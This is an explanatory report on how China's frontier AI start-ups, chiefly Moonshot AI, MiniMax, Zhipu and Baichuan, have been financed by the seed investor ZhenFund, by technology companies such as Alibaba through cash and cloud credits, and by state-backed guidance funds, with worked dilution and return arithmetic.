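# ZhenFund, Big Technology Companies and State Funds in the Financing of China's Frontier AI

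## What a seed investor does: ZhenFund and Moonshot AI

ZhenFund is a Beijing venture capital firm that buys small stakes in companies at or near their founding, usually before they have a product. Such firms are called seed investors, and Chinese sources often use the term "angel round" for a seed round. In 2023 ZhenFund joined the first round of Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot and models. It was also the first investor in Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). By October 2026 investors were buying Moonshot shares at a valuation of about $50 billion. Most of the money Moonshot had raised by then came from larger venture funds, technology companies such as Alibaba, and Chinese state-owned firms and funds.

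Moonshot is one of six start-ups known as the AI tigers. The other five are Zhipu (Z.ai abroad), MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. All six set out to train their own large language models, even though China's technology giants looked likely to win with their money, staff and computing power. By early 2024, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and Zhipu had each closed a funding round of roughly $300 million, according to ION Analytics' *Deal focus*.

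### Rounds and funds

A start-up pays for its growth by selling new shares in rounds. Wealthy individuals and small specialist funds buy shares in the seed round. Venture firms with more money take over at the Series A, when there is a team and perhaps a prototype, and continue through Series B and C. Later rounds tend to be too large for one venture fund. Strategic investors, which are operating companies that want a business advantage as well as a return, then join, along with state-backed funds and investors who mostly trade listed shares. The last step is an initial public offering (IPO), when the company lists on a stock exchange and early shareholders get a market in which to sell.

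Each round sets a valuation. The pre-money valuation is what buyer and seller agree the company is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. A company that raises $1 million at $4 million pre-money is worth $5 million post-money, and the new investors own a fifth of it. Everyone else's percentage shrinks by a fifth, so a holder of 10% now has 8%. This is called dilution. Journalists often don't specify which valuation they mean, and the difference matters later in this report.

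Most of the money a venture firm invests comes from limited partners, outside investors who do not choose the fund's investments. In China, their nationality affects what the fund can buy. A dollar fund raises US dollars, mostly from foreigners, and usually buys shares in an offshore parent company. A yuan fund raises mostly Chinese money and can invest directly in a mainland company.

ZhenFund's first fund combined dollars and yuan. In December 2011 AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported that ZhenFund and Sequoia Capital China were launching the fund with 200 million yuan, then about $30 million, split equally between the two currencies. The split allowed the fund to back companies registered in China as well as those with a "VIE" structure, in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business through contracts. Sequoia Capital China is now called HongShan, or HSG.

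### The firm and its cheques

Bob Xu and Victor Wang made their money as co-founders of New Oriental, an English tutoring school that listed in New York. Former students then came to Xu for backing. According to ZhenFund, the two men set up the firm in 2011 with Anna Fang, a Stanford MBA. The investing had begun before the firm existed, and AVCJ credited ZhenFund with 80 investments of up to $500,000 each over the preceding five years. At $500,000 each, $30 million is enough for 60 companies. A fund that invests this way can expect most of its companies to return little, and depends on a few to make up for the rest.

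ZhenFund has since raised more funds, but its partner profiles don't give the sizes of those funds or the stakes it holds. The $500,000 ceiling is fifteen years old, so its cheques are probably larger today.

Two managing partners are responsible for ZhenFund's best-known AI investments. Yusen Dai's include Moonshot, the agent company Genspark, the coding tool YouWare and vLLM, whose software runs language models efficiently. Yuan Liu, who joined in 2014 from a Maryland venture fund, made the first investments in Manus, the self-driving company Momenta and the AI start-ups Typeless and Macaron. None of the partner profiles lists any of the other five tigers. The profiles include only selected investments, so this is weak evidence that ZhenFund has no small holding in one of them, though it would have good reason to advertise an early stake in Zhipu or MiniMax.

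Dai had once sought funding as a founder himself. At 22 he left Stanford to start a company in China, and every well-known venture capitalist he met turned him down except Xu, who invested $200,000. The project failed within six months. With 300,000 yuan left, Dai and his partner started again with Jumei, an online retailer that listed in New York in 2014 at a $4 billion valuation and later lost 90% of its value. The original business plan was worthless, but Xu's investment gave him a share in whatever the founders did next.

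A seed investor anywhere typically gets a small stake, at a lower price than later investors will pay if the company does well, and a relationship with the founder that often brings the chance to invest in later rounds. In return, the founder gets a backer whose name can help attract bigger investors, and possibly introductions to them. Moonshot's angel round included ZhenFund, HSG, which had been ZhenFund's partner from 2011, and Monolith Management, a young firm whose co-founder Cao Xi had been a partner at Sequoia China. The people at these firms knew one another. Outsiders can't tell how much any single introduction mattered, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had plenty of interested investors. He had worked at Google and Meta and had already co-founded one company, Recurrent AI.

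A seed cheque is too small to pay for a frontier training run. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put the final run at about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding all earlier research and failed experiments. At the same price, $500,000 buys 250,000 hours, about 9% of this famously cheap run. ZhenFund's entire first fund would have paid for five such runs, not counting salaries.

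### Moonshot, round by round

Yang opened the company to outside investors in May 2023, when it had 20 employees and no model. The angel round with HSG, Monolith and ZhenFund followed about a month later. *Income in the past 20 days exceeds the full year* (2026), a Chinese news report in English translation, gives the valuation as $300 million, which is unusually high for a seed round in a company that small.

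Moonshot raised a Series A in two tranches in October 2023. Long-Z Investments, the venture arm of the delivery company Meituan, led the first, and Lanchi Ventures joined as another new investor. Long-Z had suggested candidates for Moonshot to hire before it owned any shares, so seed funds are not the only investors that help with recruiting. Moonshot released its first model as the round closed. This fits the arithmetic above, since the angel money paid for a team and the model came only with the larger Series A investment.

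Alibaba led the next round in February 2024, which raised more than $1 billion and valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. Part of Alibaba's contribution was in cloud computing credits. Another $300 million followed in mid-2024 at a valuation of about $3.3 billion, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

Moonshot then raised no money for well over a year. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and drew users away from Kimi, whose monthly users fell 55%, from more than 20 million to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025, according to Sacra. In December 2025 Moonshot raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, a modest rise given the time since its last round. IDG Capital led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent took part. Yang told staff in a letter of 31 December that the company held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was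 in no hurry to list, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

Moonshot then raised money quickly, even by this industry's standards. By 23 February 2026 it had raised more than $1.2 billion in successive rounds and become a decacorn, a start-up worth at least $10 billion. (The translated report prints $100 billion, clearly an error.) In May it raised $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation. Meituan's fund led again, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile invested for the first time. EqualOcean put the total at over $3.9 billion in less than six months. If that count starts with the December round, the rounds between December and May brought in about $1.4 billion.

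Moonshot AI's annual recurring revenue, a month's subscriptions and usage fees projected over a year, passed $100 million in early March and $200 million in April.

Reports of the July round disagree about its price. It opened in June at $30 billion pre-money, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). By the end of that month it had risen to $31.5 billion pre-money, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* from 钛媒体, a Chinese technology news site. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, still reported $30 billion on 22 July, citing a single source. A week later, ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, reported that the round had closed with $3.5 billion raised at a $35 billion valuation; the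 headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Most likely, $35 billion is the post-money value of the same deal, the sum of $31.5 billion and the $3.5 billion raised, and $30 billion was an early asking price. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion. The release in July of its Kimi K3 model, which approached the best American systems, changed the negotiation.

Moonshot's last private round reportedly closed by early October at a valuation of about $50 billion, with a Hong Kong listing planned for the first quarter of 2027, according to *【新股最前線】月之暗面據報完成最後一輪融資 估值500億美元 擬明年首季來港上市* (2026) in the Hong Kong business daily 香港商報. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) gives the same valuation and an "early 2027" listing. The company had by then reportedly filed confidentially with the Hong Kong exchange, but it declined to comment, according to TechNode's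 *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). It was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, which Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributes to the need for cash and a crowded queue in Hong Kong. The latest news, from 13 November, is a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Sacra, that Moonshot was still moving investors' stakes from its Cayman Islands parent to its Chinese operating company. The newspaper gave no date for a listing.

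### What is left of an early stake

Every one of those rounds diluted the people who came first. For a holder who never buys again,

final stake = first stake × the product, over all later rounds, of (1 − money raised ÷ post-money valuation).

The five rounds with a reported amount and valuation work out as follows, on the assumption that each valuation is post-money.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Fraction kept | Running product |
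|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1.0bn | $2.5bn | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mid-2024 | $0.3bn | $3.3bn | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | $0.5bn | $4.3bn | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| May 2026 | $2.0bn | $20bn | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| July 2026 | $3.5bn | $35bn | 0.90 | 0.39 |

For illustration, a seed investor that started with 5% would hold just under 2% after these rounds, worth about $0.7 billion at the July price. Alibaba's round diluted that stake far more than the others did, because Moonshot's valuation was still low when it sold $1 billion of shares. The very large rounds of 2026 each reduced early holders' stakes by only a tenth.

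The table overstates the result because it leaves out two sets of rounds. If the $1.4 billion or so from early 2026 was raised at a valuation of around $10 billion, existing holders kept 0.86 of their stakes through those rounds, and the product falls to 0.34. The Series A of October 2023 has no reported valuation. If it sold a fifth of the company, which is common at that stage, the product drops to about 0.27 and the 5% becomes 1.3%. That stake is worth roughly $470 million at a valuation of $35 billion, or $670 million at $50 billion before subtracting the dilution from the October round.

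The 5% may well be too high for ZhenFund. At a $300 million valuation, that stake would have cost $15 million, half of the firm's first fund and thirty times its old ceiling for a single cheque. A $500,000 cheque would have bought 0.17%, which on the same assumptions would now be worth about $22 million, some 45 times the investment. In a fund of sixty equal investments, one such winner would by itself return only three quarters of the fund. Seed investors normally do well because they buy in at very low valuations. Moonshot's valuation was not that low, so an early backer had to write a large first cheque or keep buying to do really well.

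Monolith has added to its Moonshot stake several times, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. After raising a $289 million fund in 2025, it set out to raise about $500 million more for Chinese AI. The same report describes a wider recovery in dollar funds for China as the Hong Kong IPO market warmed up. A firm that buys in every round protects its percentage, but it pays rising prices and is no longer only a seed investor.

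### The case against the bet

Zhu Xiaohu, who runs GSR Ventures, an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi, declined to invest in the model start-ups. He explained why in an interview with Tencent News in March 2024, weeks after Alibaba's investment. He thought that independent model companies would not survive, since they had no market or data of their own, and that their shares were too expensive. He preferred companies that build applications on other people's models and charge customers from the start.

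For most of the next two years Zhu looked right. According to an AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's article, 01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, turned in mid-2024 to AI products for law and gaming, and Baichuan moved into healthcare. Both retreated from the race to build general base models. Moonshot lost more than half its users to a free rival, the kind of accident Zhu had in mind.

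Moonshot's performance in 2026 is still hard to reconcile with the prediction. Its annualised revenue reached about $1 billion by August, from paying users whom Zhu did not expect a model company to find. Zhipu and MiniMax both filed for Hong Kong listings in December 2025. A seed fund that took "avoid them all" as investment advice would have missed its best result of the decade, at least on paper.

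The gain remains on paper. Moonshot has not listed, and its $50 billion valuation is about fifty times that August revenue. Sacra notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have already overtaken K3's July scores. Customers can switch models in an afternoon, which is a real weakness, and Zhu's argument about survival still has some force. But a seed investor can profit even if the company later fails, as long as somebody buys its shares at a good price first, and since February 2024 there has been no shortage of buyers for Moonshot. Zhu's view holds up better as a warning about picking among the six companies. In 2023 nothing obvious distinguished Yang's company from Baichuan, and a fund that chose Baichuan now owns part of a healthcare business.

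### When early rights fail: Recurrent AI

Zhu's firm, GSR, had its own interest in the matter. It had invested in Recurrent AI, the company Yang co-founded before Moonshot, which sells AI tools to businesses. In November 2024 GSR and four other Recurrent AI investors filed for arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and his Moonshot co-founder Zhang Yutao. They alleged that the two had started Moonshot and begun raising money for it without first obtaining waivers (written consent) from them as Recurrent AI shareholders.

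Early investors usually bargain for protections such as a first option on new shares, a veto over major decisions and a promise that the founder will work on nothing else. Nearly all of these apply to only one company. If the founder leaves and builds a more valuable company, shares in the first give investors no claim on the second. They are left with the founder's promise and whatever an arbitrator decides it is worth. The waiver is their only leverage, and it works only if the founder needs it before the new money arrives. Dai's history shows a better outcome for the investor, because Xu's $200,000 investment carried over from the founders' failed project to Jumei. At Recurrent AI, the earlier investors' shares did not carry over to the founder's new company.

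Yang's lawyers said the claim had no basis in law or fact. According to Chinese press reports from the end of 2024, the investors withdrew the filing. Arbitration in Hong Kong is confidential, so any settlement could have stayed private. Judging by the 2026 rounds, the dispute did not keep new investors away from Moonshot for long. A Hong Kong prospectus has to disclose material litigation and claims, so Moonshot's, when it appears, should show whether any of this claim is still outstanding.

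## What Alibaba, Tencent and other technology companies bring

In the financial year to March 2024, Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for roughly 36% of the company, according to Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). That is about 27 times as large as ZhenFund's first fund. Alibaba invested most or all of the money in the February 2024 round. It also rents out computing power and trains its own language models. Alibaba bought preferred stock, which normally entitles the holder to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company closes or is acquired.

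Paying $0.8 billion for 36% values the whole company at $2.2 billion, a little less than the $2.5 billion in press reports. Alibaba's figure is a total for the year, so it may include some shares bought earlier at a lower price.

### Paying for shares with computing

Just under half of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot was in cloud computing credits, according to two people familiar with the deal quoted in Futu News' *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a reprint of a *Financial Times* report. Moonshot therefore got a little over $400 million in cash and a little under $400 million in credits.

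Moonshot issues shares to Alibaba in return for part cash and part cloud credit. Moonshot can spend the cash on anything. The money for the credit goes into an escrow account, which holds it for an agreed purpose, and Moonshot never receives it. Moonshot uses up the credit as it trains and runs its models on Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba counts the escrow money as revenue. Microsoft and Amazon have similar deals with American AI companies, except that they hand over the cash first and the start-up agrees to spend it on their clouds. An investor may also get access to the start-up's models for use in its own products.

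A dollar of credit differs from a dollar of cash. In a hypothetical example, Alibaba spends $60 to supply computing with a list price of $100, and Moonshot could rent the same computing elsewhere for $80.

| | $100 in cash | $100 in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot shares issued | $100 | $100 |
| Cost to Alibaba | $100 | $60 |
| Value to Moonshot | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud revenue for Alibaba | None, unless Moonshot chooses its cloud | $100 |

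On these figures, an $800 million investment split evenly between cash and computing credits costs Alibaba $640 million and is worth $720 million to Moonshot. The deal looks even better in Alibaba's accounts, because the shares are an asset, so buying them doesn't reduce its profit, and the computing it supplies adds $40 of profit for every $100 of credit.

The $80 figure holds only if Moonshot could find another supplier. In early 2024 that was difficult, because American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China. Alibaba had bought large numbers of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips before Washington stopped their sale. One Chinese AI scientist told the *Financial Times* that computing was worth more than cash because it was so hard to get access to a cluster of 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its cost estimate, $400 million rents such a cluster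 for more than two years. For a start-up that can't get chips any other way, $100 of credit may well be worth more than $100 in cash, although it can't be used to pay salaries.

Alibaba was in a hurry because it wanted to earn money from its chips before Nvidia's next generation made them less valuable, and because its cloud business had been growing slowly since 2022. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the real cost of the credits was probably well below $60.

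### Three ways of choosing start-ups

Alibaba has invested in at least five of the six tigers. Futu News lists Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, personally oversaw those four investments, and the company also joined two Baichuan rounds. Investing this widely makes sense for a company that sells computing, because whichever start-up succeeds will need a lot of it. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said its cloud already hosted half of China's generative AI companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024).

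Tencent has backed at least four of the six companies. Fortune (2024) reported that it invested in Zhipu and Baichuan alongside Alibaba, and it also owns shares in MiniMax and Moonshot. Its stake in MiniMax was less than a fifth the size of Alibaba's. Tencent also sells cloud computing, with about 13% of the Chinese market in 2024 compared with Alibaba's 22%. Outside the six, it invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek and took a stake in Manus.

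Meituan's Long-Z fund led the first part of Moonshot's Series A in October 2023, and Meituan led a later round in May 2026. Meituan has no large cloud business that needs customers, so its investment looks more like a venture firm's. Long-Z's Xinyu Wang told ION Analytics that model start-ups could get ahead of the technology giants by working on the technology and the product together. Long-Z invested on that view, and four months later one of those giants became Moonshot's largest new shareholder.

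All three companies build competing models: Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and Meituan's LongCat. Users downloaded Qwen's open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers, more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba spends far more on its own AI than on anyone else's. In the June quarter of 2026 it spent $9.98 billion on equipment and infrastructure, according to Dao Insights' *Alibaba asks shareholders to bankroll its AI shopping future*. About a week of spending at that rate equals what it invested in Moonshot in the 2024 financial year.

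### MiniMax's shareholders

MiniMax has disclosed much more than Moonshot about its owners and the terms of their investment because it is publicly listed. Its prospectus, on the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure site HKEXnews, describes seven private rounds between December 2021 and August 2025 that raised about $1.56 billion in total. The angel round raised $31 million at a post-money valuation of $200 million. The largest round, which Alibaba led in March 2024, raised $654 million at a post-money valuation of $2.55 billion.

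Investors got little voting power for their money, as the list of owners before the listing shows. On most matters, each of the founders' shares has ten votes and everyone else's has one.

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The two founders' holding companies | 30.75% | 81.55% |
| Alibaba | 13.66% | 3.64% |
| miHoYo | 6.40% | 1.70% |
| HSG | 3.81% | 1.01% |
| IDG Capital | 2.80% | 0.74% |
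| Tencent | 2.58% | 0.69% |

miHoYo, the company behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, is an unusual case. It was a strategic investor that came in at the seed stage, most likely in the angel round of December 2021. (The prospectus dates its first investment to 2011, ten years before MiniMax existed.) By 2023 it was also a customer, using MiniMax's models in its own business. Seed money can evidently come from an operating company, if the company has cash to spare and a use for the product.

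MiniMax listed on 9 January 2026. Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund had agreed to buy some of its shares, which were offered at HK$151 to HK$165, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026). Institutions sought more than 70 times the shares available to them, and MiniMax sold at the top price, raising HK$4.8 billion ($619 million), according to PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*. The shares rose more than 40% on the first day, according to Caixin Global (2026).

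The offer price of HK$165 was about $21 a share. Angel investors had paid $1.69, so at that price they had made more than twelve times their money. Buyers in the Alibaba-led round had paid $10.46 and doubled their money in less than two years. If Alibaba bought its whole pre-listing stake in that round, it paid about $400 million for shares worth about $810 million. The shares sold in the angel round for a total of $31 million were worth about $390 million. The angel investors made almost as much profit as Alibaba with less than a tenth of the money, though they took a far larger risk of losing it.

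### Baichuan's retreat

Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier founded the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in April 2023. Later that year, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi joined a round of more than $300 million, in addition to $50 million in angel money, according to Li's *New unicorn is born*.

In July 2024 Baichuan raised another 5 billion yuan ($691 million) at a valuation of 20 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Backs $2.8 Billion Firm in Third Major AI Deal of 2024* (2024). The same three technology companies invested, along with funds tied to three city governments. DealStreetAsia names the funds as the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Investment Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group.

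Baichuan raised more than $1 billion but stopped competing to build general base models and turned to healthcare. There is no public sign that its backers forced the change, and competition from strong free models, including Alibaba's own, is a simpler explanation. But Alibaba and Tencent had less to lose from the retreat than an ordinary investor, because they had their own models and stakes in Baichuan's rivals. A founder who takes money from a company with five such investments can't count on that company to rescue their startup.

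### Dependence on a rival

A start-up that takes Alibaba's cloud credits buys its most important input from a competitor. By 2024, China's venture capital slump and worsening US-China relations had left AI start-ups more reliant on domestic internet companies. This reliance gave them less bargaining power over cloud prices, a person with knowledge of the deals told the *Financial Times*. The credits also let Alibaba pay for some of its own sales, so its cloud business can appear to grow faster than outside demand would justify.

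The effect on Alibaba's sales is probably small today. If Moonshot used its $400 million of credit evenly over two years, it would use $50 million a quarter, or 0.7% of the $7.14 billion in revenue that Alibaba's cloud division reported for the June quarter of 2026. In 2024 the division was smaller and growing slowly, so a few large credit deals could have visibly raised its growth rate.

Alibaba has little control over MiniMax. It had under 4% of the votes before the listing and has one appointee on the board, Chen Yingjie, who runs Alibaba's strategic investment department, according to the prospectus chapter on connected transactions on HKEXnews. miHoYo's Liu Wei has held another seat since 2023. While MiniMax was private, investors had more power than their votes alone gave them, because they also had rights to appoint directors and to make the company buy back their shares. MiniMax suspended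 the buy-back rights when it first applied to list, and the other rights ended with the listing.

Alibaba's position at Moonshot was stronger at first. Investors then held their shares through a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where the most important company decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. With 36%, Alibaba could have blocked those decisions if every share had one vote, but Moonshot hasn't published its voting terms. Later rounds have diluted Alibaba. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate a seed stake, 36% after February 2024 would have fallen to about 20% by July 2026 if Alibaba had never bought again. It did take part in the $500 million round of December 2025, but IDG Capital supplied $150 million of that, according to The Star's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*. Moonshot's other investors now include Tencent, Meituan and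 China Mobile, and they have little reason to let Alibaba run the company for its own benefit.

A start-up can still come to depend on a supplier that holds few of its votes. MiniMax bought $10.0 million of cloud services from Alibaba in 2024 and $75.9 million in 2025, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). These purchases rose from about 5% of MiniMax's research and development spending to 30%. Alibaba bought only $341,000 of access to MiniMax's models in 2025. In August 2026 MiniMax proposed raising that year's limit on its purchases from Alibaba Cloud from $115 million to $300 million, and setting a limit of $500 million for 2028.

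MiniMax says that it pays standard prices and chose Alibaba after comparing several cloud providers. Hong Kong's rules give outsiders some protection. Because Alibaba owns more than 10% of MiniMax, MiniMax must disclose these purchases, and shareholders with no interest in the deal must approve the higher limits on them. MiniMax also has other money to spend, including about $2 billion from a share sale and a convertible bond issue in July 2026, which is more than all its private rounds raised together. Public investors are now paying for much of the computing that MiniMax buys from Alibaba.

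No seed fund could have offered the start-ups an alternative to Alibaba's computing credits in 2024. Moonshot's credits alone were worth about thirteen times ZhenFund's first fund, and a fund with that much cash would still have had to find the chips. For a company without a cluster, depending on Alibaba was better than having nothing to train on. This dependence becomes less attractive as a start-up grows, because it can then raise cash from many investors and choose among computing suppliers.

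Demand for Kimi K3 has strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and in September 2026 the company was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model in return for a share of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). All three compete with Alibaba's cloud business, but Alibaba's stake in Moonshot did not prevent the talks.

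## How state-backed funds invest, and on what terms

China Mobile, a state-owned company, bought a stake in Moonshot in May 2026, three years after ZhenFund and more than two years after Alibaba. Like Alibaba, it invests directly and sells cloud and network services to AI companies. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) distinguishes state-owned companies that invest directly from government venture capital funds, which a government body manages itself. Cities and provinces run many of these funds, usually hoping to build up a local industry. The central government runs a few very large ones to steer money towards technologies it considers strategic.

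### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund starts with public money, mostly tax revenue and the proceeds of land sales. State-owned companies and state banks add more as limited partners. According to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a government agency usually acts as general partner, so it makes the investment decisions and can veto a deal. The fund may buy shares in companies itself, but 73% of the money in the paper's data went first into other funds, whose managers then chose the companies.

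In January 2026, Shanghai's three industry funds of funds picked 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI, from 53 applicants, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city's funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of the sub-funds' total 22.89 billion. Other investors would therefore supply almost four yuan for each yuan from the city's funds. Some of those investors may be state bodies, so the ratio may overstate how much private money the city attracts.

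State-backed funds often set conditions on where their money is invested. A city might put 100 million yuan into a sub-fund and require the manager to invest 150 million in local companies. A start-up from elsewhere can qualify by opening a subsidiary in the city or moving its headquarters there.

Some investors also ask for a redemption clause, which obliges the company, and sometimes the founder personally, to buy back their shares at an agreed price if the company hasn't listed by a certain date. An official who has to answer for lost public money has a strong reason to ask for one, though private investors, including MiniMax's, use them too. The clause makes the investment more like a loan. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan and the clause adds simple interest of 8% a year. If the company hasn't listed after five years, it owes 140 million yuan, probably at a time when it can't raise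 money from anyone else.

The central government has tried to loosen these conditions. KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* describes the first national guidelines for government funds, which move away from local structures and allow more room for failed investments. Under the trial rules that followed, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), funds should avoid duplicating one another's investments and crowding out private capital.

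### Two national funds

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund dates from January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that 60 billion yuan of this came from the fund's only limited partner, the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund". The Ministry of Finance, six large state banks and other state bodies own that phase. The AI fund has a 13-year life and a mandate to invest early and in small companies.

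The fund can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and is particularly interested in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Its best-known investment is in DeepSeek, which was already worth more than $50 billion when the fund bought shares in June 2026.

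The national venture capital guidance fund, launched on 26 December 2025, is much closer to ZhenFund's business. The central government put in 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion). Money from local governments, state firms, banks and private investors is meant to bring the total to 1 trillion yuan, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). A national company finances three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong area, which are to support more than 600 sub-funds. The fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its holdings.

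At least 70% of the fund's capital will go to seed-stage and early-stage companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). But Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, says the 70% rule applies to the sub-funds. If so, the rule need not cover the regional funds' direct investments, 27 of which they had already signed at the launch. If the rule covers only the central government's 100 billion yuan, it reserves 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion), more than 300 times the size of ZhenFund's first fund. If the fund reaches its full size and the rule covers all of it, the reserved amount rises to 700 billion yuan.

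This puts the state in ZhenFund's market, but the fund's limits on valuation and investment size exclude the deals that mattered most in frontier AI. Reuters (2025) reports that target companies should be worth less than 500 million yuan (about $70 million) and that no single investment may exceed 50 million yuan. Moonshot and MiniMax were each worth far more than 500 million yuan in their angel rounds. The fund also favours "hard technology" such as chips, quantum computing and aerospace. Xinhua lists AI among the fund's sectors, but the fund would be unlikely to back a consumer app built on someone else's model.

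The fund may be more a source of money for a seed firm than a competitor. Professional managers compete to run the sub-funds, whose average size is capped at 1 billion yuan. A regional fund will never be a sub-fund's largest investor, so a manager must persuade another investor to put in more than the regional fund does. There is no requirement to invest in a particular place.

Guo Fangming, a finance ministry official, described the fund as an "angel investor" that absorbs early risk. The ministry says it will judge the fund on policy results and compliance rather than on the profit or loss of individual projects. Seed investing depends on that tolerance of failure, but it is hard to know whether auditors will be as tolerant in ten years.

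### Zhipu, StepFun and 01.AI: money from cities

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, and by 2025 it was attracting investment from several city governments. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including two Hangzhou state-owned firms, according to the AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned company in the southern city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan, and Chengdu's High-Tech Zone also took part. Beijing's AI industry fund added 200 million yuan in April. In July two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, promised 1 billion yuan.

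Zhipu raised at least 2.2 billion yuan from these deals in about four months, even if the March total already includes Zhuhai's money. It needed the money because it lost about $325 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about $26 million. At that rate, Shanghai's 1 billion yuan would cover less than three months of losses, although accounting losses can differ from cash spent.

Published totals for Zhipu's private fundraising range from over 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds to 16 billion in about fifteen. Caixin's digest gives more than 10 billion before the Shanghai deal. Zhipu's prospectus supports the lowest total, putting the money raised before the listing at about $1.15 billion, or 8.1 billion to 8.3 billion yuan depending on the exchange rate. The higher totals probably include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. For example, Shanghai's investment came in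 instalments, and only the first had arrived when Zhipu announced the deal, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*.

The 2025 city money, if all of it arrived, made up roughly a quarter of the private funding reported in Zhipu's prospectus. The five largest shareholders at the listing were the chairman, Liu Debing, with 20.8%, the venture firm Legend Capital with 6.2%, the co-founder Tang Jie with 6.1%, Meituan with 3.9% and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group with 3.7%, according to etnet. No city fund was among them. The cities had invested late, when the company was already worth over 20 billion yuan and 1 billion yuan bought less than 5%, and they had split the purchase among many bodies.

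Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. It sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20, which raised about HK$4.3 billion and valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). If Shanghai's investors had bought in at a valuation of a little over 20 billion yuan, their stake had roughly doubled in value in six months. The shares later rose more than tenfold at one point, according to Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*. Five months after the listing, Zhipu announced plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan more on Shanghai's STAR Market.

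StepFun has also taken money from state investors in Shanghai, where it is based. 01.AI secured state money from Hangzhou on unusually clear terms. According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026), investors backed by Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed in October 2026 to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, and 01.AI agreed to set up its headquarters in Linping. The company will also build a base there to help businesses adopt AI.

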